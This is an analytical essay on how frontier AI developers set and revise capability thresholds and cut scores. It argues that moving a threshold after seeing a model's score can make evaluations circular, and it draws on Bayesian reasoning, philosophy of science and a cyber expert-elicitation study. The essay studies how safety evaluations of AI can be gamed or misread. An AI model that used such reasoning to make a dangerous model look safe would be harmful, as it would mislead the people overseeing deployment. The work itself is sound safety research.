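# Revising capability thresholds from the results they are used to interpret

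## How one set of results can shape both the experts' judgement and the threshold

A capability threshold describes in words what an AI model must be able to do before its developer should apply stricter safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced models publish these thresholds in their safety policies, most often for biological and chemical weapons assistance, cyberattacks and automating AI research. To find out whether a new model has reached a threshold, a company tests the model and asks experts what the results mean. Companies also revise their thresholds, often after seeing how models have scored.

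Suppose experts judge a model's danger mainly from its test scores, and the company then adjusts the threshold to fit their judgement. The experts' judgement, the threshold and the decision about the model will then agree, but this agreement proves little because all three are based on the same few scores.

### From a description to a number

Older industries usually set limits on risk itself. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most one chance in a billion per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Regulators can use such a figure because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, points out that AI developers have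 no comparable history. Most of them therefore use capability as a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability captures the possibility of harm but often leaves out the circumstances, such as who the likely attackers are.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a typical example. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

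That description contains no number, and evaluators can't tell whether a model meets it just by looking at the model. They need a test and a cut score, which is the result they take to show that a model has reached the capability threshold, or may have. OpenAI calls its cut scores "indicative thresholds" and sets them before it runs the tests. The verdict is the decision about whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reaches the verdict by weighing the scores with other evidence, including how sound the tests were. A cut score therefore rarely settles the verdict alone. It still matters a great deal, because if a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

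The panel is the group of experts whose judgements set a cut score, grade a model's outputs or decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. They may be company staff or outsiders, and the same people may do more than one of these jobs. A round is one cycle of testing a model, giving a verdict and, if necessary, revising the threshold.

### Why experts have to supply the link

Evaluators cannot observe severe harm directly in a test. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It acknowledges that some of the harms it guards against have never happened. Testing the full extent of a biological or cyber risk also raises legal and safety problems, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), so evaluators use proxies. For example, they might ask biology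 novices to attempt a safe version of the laboratory work, some with the model's help and some with only ordinary online resources.

Someone then has to decide what level of real-world danger each proxy score corresponds to, which the Forum counts among the hardest parts of the work. One common approach is to use the level of a human expert, such as a virologist with a doctorate, as a benchmark and treat results well below it as reassuring. This rests on a judgement that risk becomes unacceptable only as novices with a model get close to expert level. Where direct evidence is thin, evaluators may rely on specialists' opinions and add a safety margin.

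The wording of the thresholds leaves even more to the panel's judgement. Many cyber thresholds depend on whether a model gives attackers "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that developers must judge how much help that is. There is also no settled method to adopt. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which 166 experts answered in 2024, begins by noting that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

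The panel's judgement could be checked against an outside criterion, meaning evidence about the real capability or harm that doesn't depend on the test scores or the panel's view of them. In medicine, a biopsy can provide this check on a blood test. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is often a laboratory trial, which is slow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported an extensive trial on biological risk and found that the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such studies finish (Anthropic, 2026). In many rounds, the panel therefore has little besides the scores to go on.

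### The loop

In an invented example, a developer has a test of 100 questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Before a new model arrives, its panel sets the cut score at 60, roughly what the members think a trained scientist would get.

1. Evaluators test the model, and it scores 66.
2. The panel reads the score, perhaps with a sample of the answers, and forms a view of how dangerous the model is.
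3. On the strength of that view, the panel confirms the cut score of 60 or moves it.
4. Evaluators compare the 66 with the cut score and give the verdict on the same model.

The score of 66 has now counted twice, as the result under judgement and as a reason for the standard. The same circularity would arise if the developer had never set a cut score, but it would be harder for an outsider to notice because there would be no earlier cut score of 60 to compare with.

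Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for something close to this sequence. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model could reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. These thresholds may draw on test results and expert assessments. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with internal and external experts as needed. If the risk looks acceptable and the critical level still distant, Google may update the alert threshold as part of its response. This is sensible, because an alert that goes off far too early needs correcting, and Google also provides for adjusting the thresholds when progress is reducing the safety margin. Whether an update is circular depends on what the experts knew apart from the score that set off the alert.

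### Three forms of the loop

In the simplest case, the panel already knows the model's score when it chooses the cut score. The members see the score of 66, read some answers and find them less impressive than they had expected. They move the cut score to 70 and conclude that the model has not crossed it. They may well be right, perhaps because the questions were easier than anyone had realised. But a reader who learns only that the model "scored 66, below the cut score of 70" will mistake what was largely a decision for a finding. A panel that always put the cut score four points above the latest result would clear every model it assessed. Anxious experts might instead lower the cut score, for example to 55 after seeing a score of 58. Frontier Model Forum says that a plan written in advance can help prevent "retroactive adjustment of evaluation criteria", but adds that evaluators often discover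 flaws in a test only while running it.

A second form of the loop needs no change to any number. The cut score stays at 60. The developer tells the panel that the model scored 66, six points over the line, and asks for the probability that a novice with this model could produce a dangerous agent. Before the test the experts had put it at 2 per cent; now they say 10. The developer then reports that expert risk estimates support a cut score of 60. They do not, or hardly, since the experts raised their estimates because the score was above 60. Had the developer first moved the line to 70 and told the panel that the model fell short of it, the experts might have stayed at 2 per cent, and the developer could have cited that as support for 70. I would expect this

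 form to mislead more people than a moved cut score does, because a probability in per cent looks like a different kind of evidence from a test score. Adding experts does not help much either. Twenty people who have all read the same score sheet can agree without knowing anything that the sheet did not tell them. A trial with novices, graded by people who had never seen the 66, would be another matter.

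The remaining form concerns the threshold's wording. Suppose the capability threshold describes a model that "can help a person with basic training make a known biological agent". After the score of 66 comes in, the developer rewrites the threshold to require that the model guide such a person through the whole process without expert supervision. The score and the cut score of 60 stay the same, but the verdict changes because the test covers only fixing failed procedures, so passing it no longer shows that a model has reached the threshold. The new wording may describe the real danger better, and developers do reword thresholds for that stated reason, as Anthropic's version log (2026) records. But rewording has wider effects than moving a cut score because it changes what every test for that threshold is supposed to detect, including tests that earlier models have already taken. The threshold's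 meaning can also change without an edit. If it uses the word "significant" to describe the help, a panel that has just seen the 66 can start to read that word more strictly.

### Why thresholds have to change at all

A ban on revision would stop developers from moving a cut score or rewriting a threshold after seeing a result, but experts could still base their risk estimates on the scores or read a word like "significant" more strictly. Without revision, the thresholds would also soon stop working. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds provisions for updating in 12 companies' policies.

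One reason is that tests become saturated: models score so high on them that they no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) defined saturation statistically, as the top models being indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 tests of language models. If the next three models in the invented example score 97, 98 and 98, the cut score of 60 will flag them all, but the panel will not learn which is the most dangerous. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes are not strong evidence that the risk is high either.

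A saturated test is expensive to replace, and until it is replaced, the verdict on a model depends less on scores and more on expert judgement. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates that human comparison data for 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people attempting each, would cost more than a million dollars. The essay also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's tests for the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, and that the verdict that it lacked this ability came from a survey of 16 of the company's own researchers.

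Threat models, which describe who might use an AI model to do harm and by what steps, change too. Attackers learn new techniques and defenders fix old vulnerabilities, so the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to keep updating their cyber threat models from incident reports and other intelligence. If specialists learned that the real obstacle for a would-be poisoner was getting hold of materials, a score of 66 on fixing laboratory procedures would matter less than it had seemed to. Better prompting or tools can have the opposite effect, because a model that scores 66 today might score 74 next month when someone else uses it. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement of a model's capability as a lower bound.

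First guesses at thresholds are often poor. After more than two years with its policy, Anthropic found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In July 2026, the company wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. A developer that kept a bad first guess for the sake of consistency would not improve safety.

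### What mistakes cost

If the cut score is too high, a developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, and the model could cause harm on the scale that OpenAI defines as severe. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests, so developers may prefer to examine too many models closely. This is a good argument for more testing, but it does not determine where to set a cut score when crossing it has much heavier consequences than another week of tests.

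In August 2026, after internal tests and expert assessments of a forthcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the higher of its two thresholds. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its uses as an agent. If a verdict like that is mistaken, the developer has wasted time and money, and defenders wait longer for a tool that could help them find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic argues that a pause could also harm society, because if one developer pauses while less careful competitors carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that argument, though its merit does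 not depend on who makes it, and the company says that the situation has not yet arisen.

Developers also notice false alarms sooner than missed dangers. A false alarm affects a developer within days, and the people affected are often close to those who set the cut score. A missed danger may stay hidden until somebody exploits it. A panel that learns only from complaints will therefore tend to raise its cut scores.

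## How to tell a circular revision from ordinary learning

A developer can truthfully announce that it "updated the threshold in light of new results" both when it has learned that its test was too easy and when it has moved the threshold to let its latest model pass. Telling the two cases apart requires checking how many times the developer counted the results in its reasoning and what other evidence it had.

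### Counting a result once

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in. Suppose that before a test the panel puts the chance that a model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then scores 66. The panel thinks such a score four times as likely from a model that has the ability as from one that lacks it. That figure of 4 is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is to multiply the odds by it:

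1/4 × 4 = 1, which is even odds, or 50 per cent.

There is nothing circular about this. Experts who stayed at 20 per cent after a result like that would be ignoring evidence.

Now suppose that the developer's risk team takes the panel's 50 per cent as "the expert view" and combines it with "the test result", which again has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and counting the result once more would give 94 per cent, though nobody has learned anything new since the panel reached 50. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) illustrates the mistake with a detective who finds an expensive earring and some hair at a crime scene and names a rich guest as the likeliest murderer. The detective can't then count the same earring and hair as further evidence against the guest.

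Counting a result twice can also make a model look safer than the evidence supports. A low score with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 lowers the panel's estimate from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. Counting the same score again lowers it to 1.5 per cent, and a developer might well relax its safeguards because of the difference.

An estimate of 80 per cent would be right if a separate laboratory trial also had a likelihood ratio of 4 and, under either hypothesis, its outcome did not depend on the test score. In general, the second ratio must be calculated with the first result taken as known. If the second result only repeats the first, it is certain under either hypothesis, so its ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 50 per cent. Most real cases fall between these two. A second group of experts who grade a new sample of the same model's answers will add a little evidence, perhaps a ratio of 1.5,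 which would raise the estimate to 60 per cent.

### Why any cut score can agree with the experts

Double counting makes real evidence look stronger than it is. A developer can also find that the experts agree perfectly with its cut score when it has no evidence for that score.

Suppose four models have scored 42, 55, 66 and 71. The experts know the scores and the current cut score, and they call any model that scores above the cut score dangerous. The developer wants to choose between cut scores of 50, 60 and 70. The last column of the table adds a trial with novices, run by people who had not seen any scores. In that trial, only the model that scored 71 gave dangerous help.

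| Cut score | Models the experts call dangerous | Agreement with the experts | Agreement with the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55, 66, 71 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 60 | 66, 71 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 70 | 71 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The cut score *c* marks a model as dangerous when the model's score *s* is greater than *c*. The experts use the same condition, so they agree with the cut score about every model, whatever *c* is. A cut score of 3 would produce the same perfect agreement as one of 98. Testing more models wouldn't help choose between them, because perfect agreement is equally probable under every cut score, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1.

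Real experts don't follow the cut score so closely. If they called the third model harmless even though it scored 66 against a cut score of 60, their dissent would be informative. But a developer that sees only a high rate of agreement cannot tell how much its panel is simply following the cut score.

The trial is an outside criterion, so it gives the developer a reason to prefer some cut scores to others. It supports 70 over 60 and 60 over 50. It doesn't support 70 over 67, because any cut score from 66 to just under 71 sorts these four models the same way. A trial can also give wrong results.

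A revision also stops being circular if the developer tests it in a way that could show it to be wrong. For example, a developer that raises its threshold from 60 to 70 might predict that the next model to score in the sixties will fail to help novices in the laboratory, and then run the trial. A new score alone is not enough. If the next model scores 68 and the same panel calls it harmless, knowing that the threshold is now 70, the panel's agreement with the threshold was as certain in advance as it was for the original result.

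### Using part of a theory to test another part

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over what counts as a result that could have gone the other way. The question is difficult because scientists nearly always need part of a theory to interpret the evidence for it. Clark Glymour offered a solution, which became known as bootstrapping, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). His *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* (online edition, 2022) says that scientific arguments often credit or blame a fragment of a theory and not the whole. A scientist may therefore use one fragment to derive a test of another from the evidence. But the derivation must not guarantee a favourable instance whatever the evidence had been, a condition quoted in *Bootstrapping in Un-Natural Sciences* (online edition, 2023).

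Under the gas law, for example, pressure times volume, divided by temperature, is constant for a given body of gas. A chemist can calculate the constant from one set of readings, and the law will fit them, but it would have fitted any readings. A second set tests the law, because the chemist can calculate the constant again and compare. If the first set gives 0.020 and the second 0.025, and the instruments are working properly, the results count against the law.

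In this example the law helps to test itself. According to *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*, Glymour at first allowed this, which was later nicknamed "macho-bootstrapping", but after objections from critics including David Christensen and Bas van Fraassen, he required the helping assumptions to be different from the hypothesis under test. The stricter version suits capability thresholds well. A panel assessing a cut score of 60 may assume, for instance, that a novice with expert-level advice could finish the procedure, but not that models above 60 are dangerous, since that is the hypothesis under test.

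A developer can meet this condition with little effort. The cut score of 60 rested on a guess about what a trained scientist would get, so the developer could give the questions to 30 trained scientists. An average of 61 would support the guess, while 85 would refute it. Either way, the developer would still be relying on the rest of its theory, including the idea that scientist-level advice is the level to worry about.

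*The irrelevance of bootstrapping* (Christensen, 1990) argues that the repair fails completely as an account of which evidence is relevant to which hypothesis, and that similar modifications must fail too. This is a serious objection to a general theory of evidence, but less serious if the condition is used only as a filter. The developer can disregard a check on a cut score if the check could not have failed. When a check could have failed and didn't, someone still has to ask whether it had anything to do with danger. For example, a prediction that more dangerous models will have longer instruction manuals could easily fail, but its success would be no reason to trust a cut score.

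### Data that went into building the hypothesis

A blunter rule is that data used to build a hypothesis can never count in its favour. John Worrall is the philosopher most associated with this "no double use" rule, but in *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006) he regards the simple version as wrong. For example, a nineteenth-century physicist who already accepted that light is a wave could measure the spacing of the bright and dark fringes in an experiment and calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The measurement supports the claim about the wavelength, even though it was used to build that claim. It does not support the wave theory, which the physicist had to assume to do the calculation.

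Worrall contrasts this with creationists who explain fossils by saying that God made the rocks with those patterns already in them. The fossils are an excellent reason for someone who is already a creationist to accept this version of creationism, but no reason for anyone else to become a creationist.

The developer that moves its cut score from 60 to 70 after a score of 66 is in a similar position. If the test measures the dangerous ability and this model lacks it, then the cut score can't be below 66. The score conclusively supports that conditional statement, but the developer ran the test to find out whether the model lacks the ability.

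Worrall describes two ways evidence can support the general theory. Sometimes a result follows from the theory without any adjustment. Copernicus, for example, needed no special assumption to explain why Mars periodically seems to move backwards in the sky, because this happens whenever the Earth overtakes it. More often, a theory adjusted to fit one set of facts goes on to predict another. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, Adams and Leverrier worked backwards from the discrepancy to an unseen planet, Neptune. Its discovery supported Newton's theory, which had gained no new support from fitting the orbit of Uranus.

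The explanation that "the questions were easier than we realised" can also be tested with evidence other than the model's score. If it is true, trained scientists who have never seen the model should also score well above 60. If they average 58, the developer can no longer use it to explain the model's 66 or to justify moving the threshold.

Alan Musgrave, whose views Worrall is disputing, complained that the no-double-use rule makes evidence depend on biography. Suppose two developers both have a cut score of 70, but one chose it before the 66 came in and the other chose it afterwards. Why should the same score mean something different for each? Deborah Mayo answers that this depends on the procedure behind each number. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), a hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse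 fit had the hypothesis been false.

This puts Mayo between those who always forbid reusing data and those who never object to it. Someone who measures a desk and reports that it is 150 centimetres long has built the hypothesis entirely from the data. This is harmless because careful measurement with a tape rarely gives a false length. The risk of error is much higher when a researcher looks for differences between breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 health measures and reports only the most striking one. If no real differences exist, a single test at the usual standard has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but the whole search has a chance of about 64 per cent. The worst procedure is to explain away every unfavourable result, which doesn't test the hypothesis because no result could lead anyone to give it up.

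We can distinguish the two developers by asking what each would have done if the model had scored 75. The first would have had to say the model crossed its threshold. If the second would have raised its threshold to 80, it would have cleared the model at any score, dangerous or not, and the actual score of 66 doesn't support its threshold of 70. Outsiders can rarely be sure what a company would have done, and Mayo concedes that one can't always calculate severity. Mayo places the burden on whoever claims to have tested the hypothesis, which seems right here because the developer knows how it chose the number.

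### Fitting and testing with the same data

Climate scientists face the same question when they tune their models. They don't know exactly how much tiny airborne particles cool the Earth, so they choose the value that best fits past temperatures. Many think those temperatures can't then count as evidence for the model. Steele and Werndl argue that they can, at least under Bayesian reasoning.

Their argument starts from two families of simple models, one of straight lines and one of curves. Each has two adjustable numbers that can take the values 1 to 4, so each family has 16 members. To find how probable the data *E* are under the family of lines *L*, one takes every member in turn, multiplies the probability it gives the data by its plausibility within the family, and adds up:

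Pr(*E* | *L*) = Pr(*E* | *L*₁,₁) × Pr(*L*₁,₁ | *L*) + … + Pr(*E* | *L*₄,₄) × Pr(*L*₄,₄ | *L*).

Doing the same for the curves gives a likelihood ratio between the families. The scientist has used the data once, to learn both which members fit best and which family does better. Each family is scored by how well its members fit on average, weighted by plausibility, so one member that happens to fit perfectly isn't enough to give the whole family a high score.

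Steele and Werndl find the same pattern in published climate research. Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that included both natural and human influences on the climate with models that included only human ones. The models that best fitted the temperature records all came from the first group. The same records also narrowed the likely range of the particles' cooling effect to about half the researchers' starting range.

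A panel could reason in this way about a model and a test together. Suppose it starts with a 20 per cent chance that the model has the dangerous ability and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that the test is too easy. A model with the ability has an 80 per cent chance of scoring above 60, whether or not the test is too easy. A model without it has an 80 per cent chance if the test is too easy and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. These figures give the likelihood ratio of 4 from the earlier calculation. When the model scores 66, the chance that it has the ability and the chance that the test is too easy both rise to 50 per cent.

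The panel is justified in suspecting the test because of the score. If the test turns out to be well pitched, the chance that the model has the ability is 80 per cent. If the test turns out to be too easy, the score of 66 is uninformative and the chance is 20 per cent, where the panel started. A developer that raises the line to 70 and reports the model as "below the cut score" has therefore treated an uninformative result as reassuring. The panel can find out which case it is in by having the 30 scientists sit the test.

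Others have replied to Steele and Werndl, and the two have refined their own position. Frisch (2014), in *Model Tuning and Predictivism*, rejects both the climate scientists' ban and the view that tuning is just ordinary testing. He argues that in some cases, including tuning, a successful prediction confirms a model more than a fit does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* explains one possible reason, which goes back to John Maynard Keynes: someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other ground for it, whereas a hypothesis made to fit the data may have none. If so, the order matters only as a clue to what else supports the hypothesis. Steele and Werndl, in *Model-Selection Theory*, still call the no-double-counting rule too crude. But *Model Tuning in Climate Science* turns from Bayesian reasoning to classical statistical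 methods, including cross-validation, which supports part of the case for separate data. In cross-validation, the analyst fits a model on some of the data and tests it on the rest, because a model usually looks more accurate on the data it was fitted to.

The Bayesian defence also requires a panel to give starting probabilities that do not already reflect the result. Steele and Werndl allow people who know the result to reconstruct what they would have believed without it, but they admit that nobody is sure how to do this. Experts who have just read a score of 66 will find it hard to say honestly what they would have thought otherwise. The panel can avoid this problem by writing down the 20 per cent before it sees the score.

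The panel must also have thought of all the serious possibilities. The test might be neither well pitched nor too easy, for example, if the questions had leaked into the model's training data. Steele and Werndl use the term "catch-all" for the possibility that none of the listed hypotheses is true. If nobody can say how probable the evidence would be under the catch-all, a scientist can still compare the listed hypotheses with one another but can't say how confident to be in any of them overall. The panel's 50 per cent would then hold only on the assumption that its list was complete.

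### When nobody trusts the instrument either

Giving a test to trained scientists helps only if a scientist's score is a fair guide to what the same score means for a model. The sociologist Harry Collins described a general form of this doubt after studying the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that a detector had picked them up. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To know whether their detectors were good, they had to know whether there were waves to detect, and to know that they needed a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarizes it as a circle in which a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome.

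AI tests raise a closely parallel problem, because we judge a test by whether it flags the dangerous models but rely on a good test to tell us which models are dangerous.

Collins thought that calibration (checking an instrument against a known signal) could not break the circle by itself. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes Collins's view that an agreement essentially external to the experiment breaks it. Allan Franklin answered that calibration is a reasonable way to check results independently of how anyone interprets them. Weber's critics could feed artificial pulses into a detector and see whether it picked them up. Collins replied that Weber could have held out longer by denying that an electrical pulse was a fair stand-in for a gravitational wave. By 1975 physicists had agreed that Weber's claim was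 unsubstantiated, though Collins and Franklin still disagreed about what had justified that conclusion.

Franklin's advice is better for someone who has to run a test next month. If virologists average 62 and first-year students 25, the test at least separates people whose skill is already known. Collins's doubt remains, because a virologist who scores 62 can also do lab work, while a model with the same score may only have learned what is in the textbooks. But the doubt is now specific to one proxy, and a trial with novices could address it.

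Experimenters can also check an instrument by interfering with what they are observing. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that a biologist who injects fluid into a cell and sees through the microscope that it swells as expected gains confidence in both the microscope and the observation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physics experiments. Similarly, a developer could train a copy of its model without virology texts and see whether the score drops. If it stayed at 66, the test would probably be measuring something other than knowledge of virology.

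For a long time, thermometry had no trusted standard. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms requires a thermometer, and thermometers filled with different fluids disagreed. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, then when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. The philosopher Hasok Chang recounts this history in *Inventing Temperature*. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault began testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, instead of asking which fluid was correct. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026).

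This didn't prove the air thermometer right, because someone could always think of another condition to vary. Mapping Ignorance reports Chang's view that physicists eventually had to use trained judgement to decide when the agreement was good enough to build on. According to the notes to an episode of The HPS Podcast, Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration, in which people start from an imperfect position and use the outcomes of their inquiry to correct it.

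A developer could easily cite Chang in defence of any revision, but Regnault had thermometers that could disagree with each other, and the mercury ones did. Experts who have all read the same score sheet are more like twenty readings from one thermometer. To follow Regnault, a developer would have separate teams write versions of its test without seeing each other's questions, then check whether the versions led to the same verdicts on the same models. If they didn't, the developer would have good reason not to rely on that kind of test. Agreement would meet only a minimum condition, because several trivia quizzes might also agree while having nothing to do with biological weapons. A series of corrections may also lead nowhere useful, since a cut score that rises with every new model can look like steady refinement to people inside the company.

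### Sorting a revision

Anyone who has to assess a proposed revision can put these questions to it in order.

1. Has anyone counted the same result twice, for instance by adding a test score to an expert estimate that already reflects it? If so, remove one of the two and see whether the case for the revision still stands.
2. Would the developer's procedure have supported the revision whatever the evidence had been? If it would, the evidence gives the revision no support, and using the new threshold to judge the same results as if it were independent of them is circular.
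3. Does an outside criterion support the revision, or has it survived a relevant check that it could have failed? If so, the revision is sound, as far as that evidence reaches.
4. If there has been no such check, what is the developer doing with the new threshold in the meantime? If it treats the threshold as a guess and says what result would reverse it, the revision is doubtful and may yet prove sound. If it already cites the threshold as independent grounds for clearing the model whose score prompted the change, the revision is circular.

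## Setting the first threshold before the results are seen

If the developer fixes the cut score before running the test, the model's result cannot influence it. The expert panel then has to judge a model it has never seen. One way is to describe a hypothetical model by what it can do on the test, ask the experts how much risk it would pose, and repeat the question for increasingly capable models. The answers form a curve relating test results to risk, and the developer sets the cut score at the point where the risk exceeds what it will accept.

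### Asking about a supposed model

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this with cyberattacks in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. A model that solves one puzzle can usually solve those that took humans less time, so the hardest puzzle it can solve is a reasonable summary of its ability.

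The researchers asked experts about one step of an imagined crime in which a gang gets into a large American company's systems through targeted phishing emails, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the chance that the gang manages to create and deploy the malware, assuming the phishing has worked and the gang can use the model freely. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25 per cent for a gang without a model, and the experts took that as their baseline. For each of five puzzles, they then estimated the chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve.

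The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a method for collecting expert estimates. Each puzzle took 15 minutes.

1. Investigate: each expert reads a description of the puzzle and writes down a probability and a short reason.
2. Discuss: the experts look at one another's estimates and talk about them with a moderator. They try to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, but they don't have to agree.
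3. Estimate: each expert gives a revised probability.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the revised probabilities mathematically.

The experts worked in two groups, and the table shows the averages of their revised estimates.

| Hardest puzzle solved | Fastest human team | All experts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 36% | 42% | 28% |
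| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 35% | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 48% | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 58% | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time would raise the gang's chance from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

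That last range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. Group A thought that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles were too tidy, because real malware involves many connected problems. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The answers from the five experts who completed every question are therefore closer to two opinions than five. Murray and colleagues note that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, but a study of how much a model helps real people might.

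The organisers invited twenty experts to the panel. Eleven accepted, but only nine came, and two of those left after an hour. Of the seven who finished, the organisers excluded two because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misunderstood the question. Excluding them was sensible, but the organisers could already see the estimates when they did it, and with so few experts each exclusion matters. If one more expert had answered 25 per cent for Frog WAF, the average would have fallen from 58 to 53. A developer could avoid the problem by testing the experts' understanding before the first estimate and stating in advance who will be excluded.

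Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Shuffling them would help, but it is harder to stop the experts from thinking about real models. For the easiest puzzle, one expert reasoned that existing models could already solve it, so any large effect should have been visible in the world. This does no harm here, because the expert was drawing on earlier models and the cut score only has to be independent of the model it will be used to judge.

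### From the curve to a cut score

Suppose a developer will accept a rise in the gang's chance from 25 to 40 per cent, but no more. The average for all experts passes 40 somewhere between Unbreakable (35.4 per cent at 123 minutes) and Just Another Pickle Jail (48.2 per cent at 244 minutes). A straight line between the two gives

123 + (40 − 35.4) / (48.2 − 35.4) × (244 − 123) ≈ 166 minutes.

The cut score is set at the difficulty of a puzzle that took the fastest human team about 2 hours 45 minutes. Before the test, the developer writes down this cut score, the number of attempts the model will get, and whether it must solve such puzzles once or consistently. The experts asked about the last two points, and Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts' answers relied on different assumptions.

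The calculation looks more exact than it is. Using only Group A's estimates, the cut score drops to about 38 minutes, where that group's average first passes 40 per cent. Group B's estimates give no cut score, because their average for the gang reaches only 38 per cent even at Frog WAF. The cut score also depends heavily on the tolerated rise. A developer that would accept 35 per cent instead of 40 gets a cut score of about 40 minutes, because the experts thought Unbreakable no more worrying than Network Tools, though Unbreakable took the human team three times as long. One expert explained that it was more tedious than creative. Murray and colleagues offer their curve only as a picture of the general trend, and a developer that used it would do well to publish each group's cut score beside the average.

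### Where the tolerated risk comes from

Cybersecurity experts can estimate how much a model would help a gang, but that expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much extra crime society should accept. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked participants who should set thresholds, on a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. Leaving the decision to AI companies alone averaged −1.43, the lowest score in the survey, and leaving it to governments alone averaged −0.42. Leaving it to panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people averaged 1.08. Participants also agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process.

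They were less sure how to justify a capability threshold. The average score was 1.05 for basing it on threat models, 0.61 for basing it on studies of how much AI helps people, and 0.54 for basing it on a limit for risk itself. People from the private sector were neutral about using a risk limit, averaging −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70. Yet without some limit on risk, the 40 per cent in the worked example is arbitrary.

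Expected harm is a natural place to start. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. If a model changes only the chance of success, then

extra harm = attempts × (chance with the model − chance without it) × harm per success.

To continue the example with invented figures, suppose that 200 gangs a year get as far as installing malware, that 30 per cent of those with working malware complete the crime, and that each completed crime costs $5 million. Working malware then costs its victims $1.5 million on average. If the share of gangs whose malware works rises from 25 to 40 per cent, the added harm is 200 × 0.15 × $1.5 million, or $45 million a year. If society would tolerate that much extra harm, the cut score is 2 hours 45 minutes.

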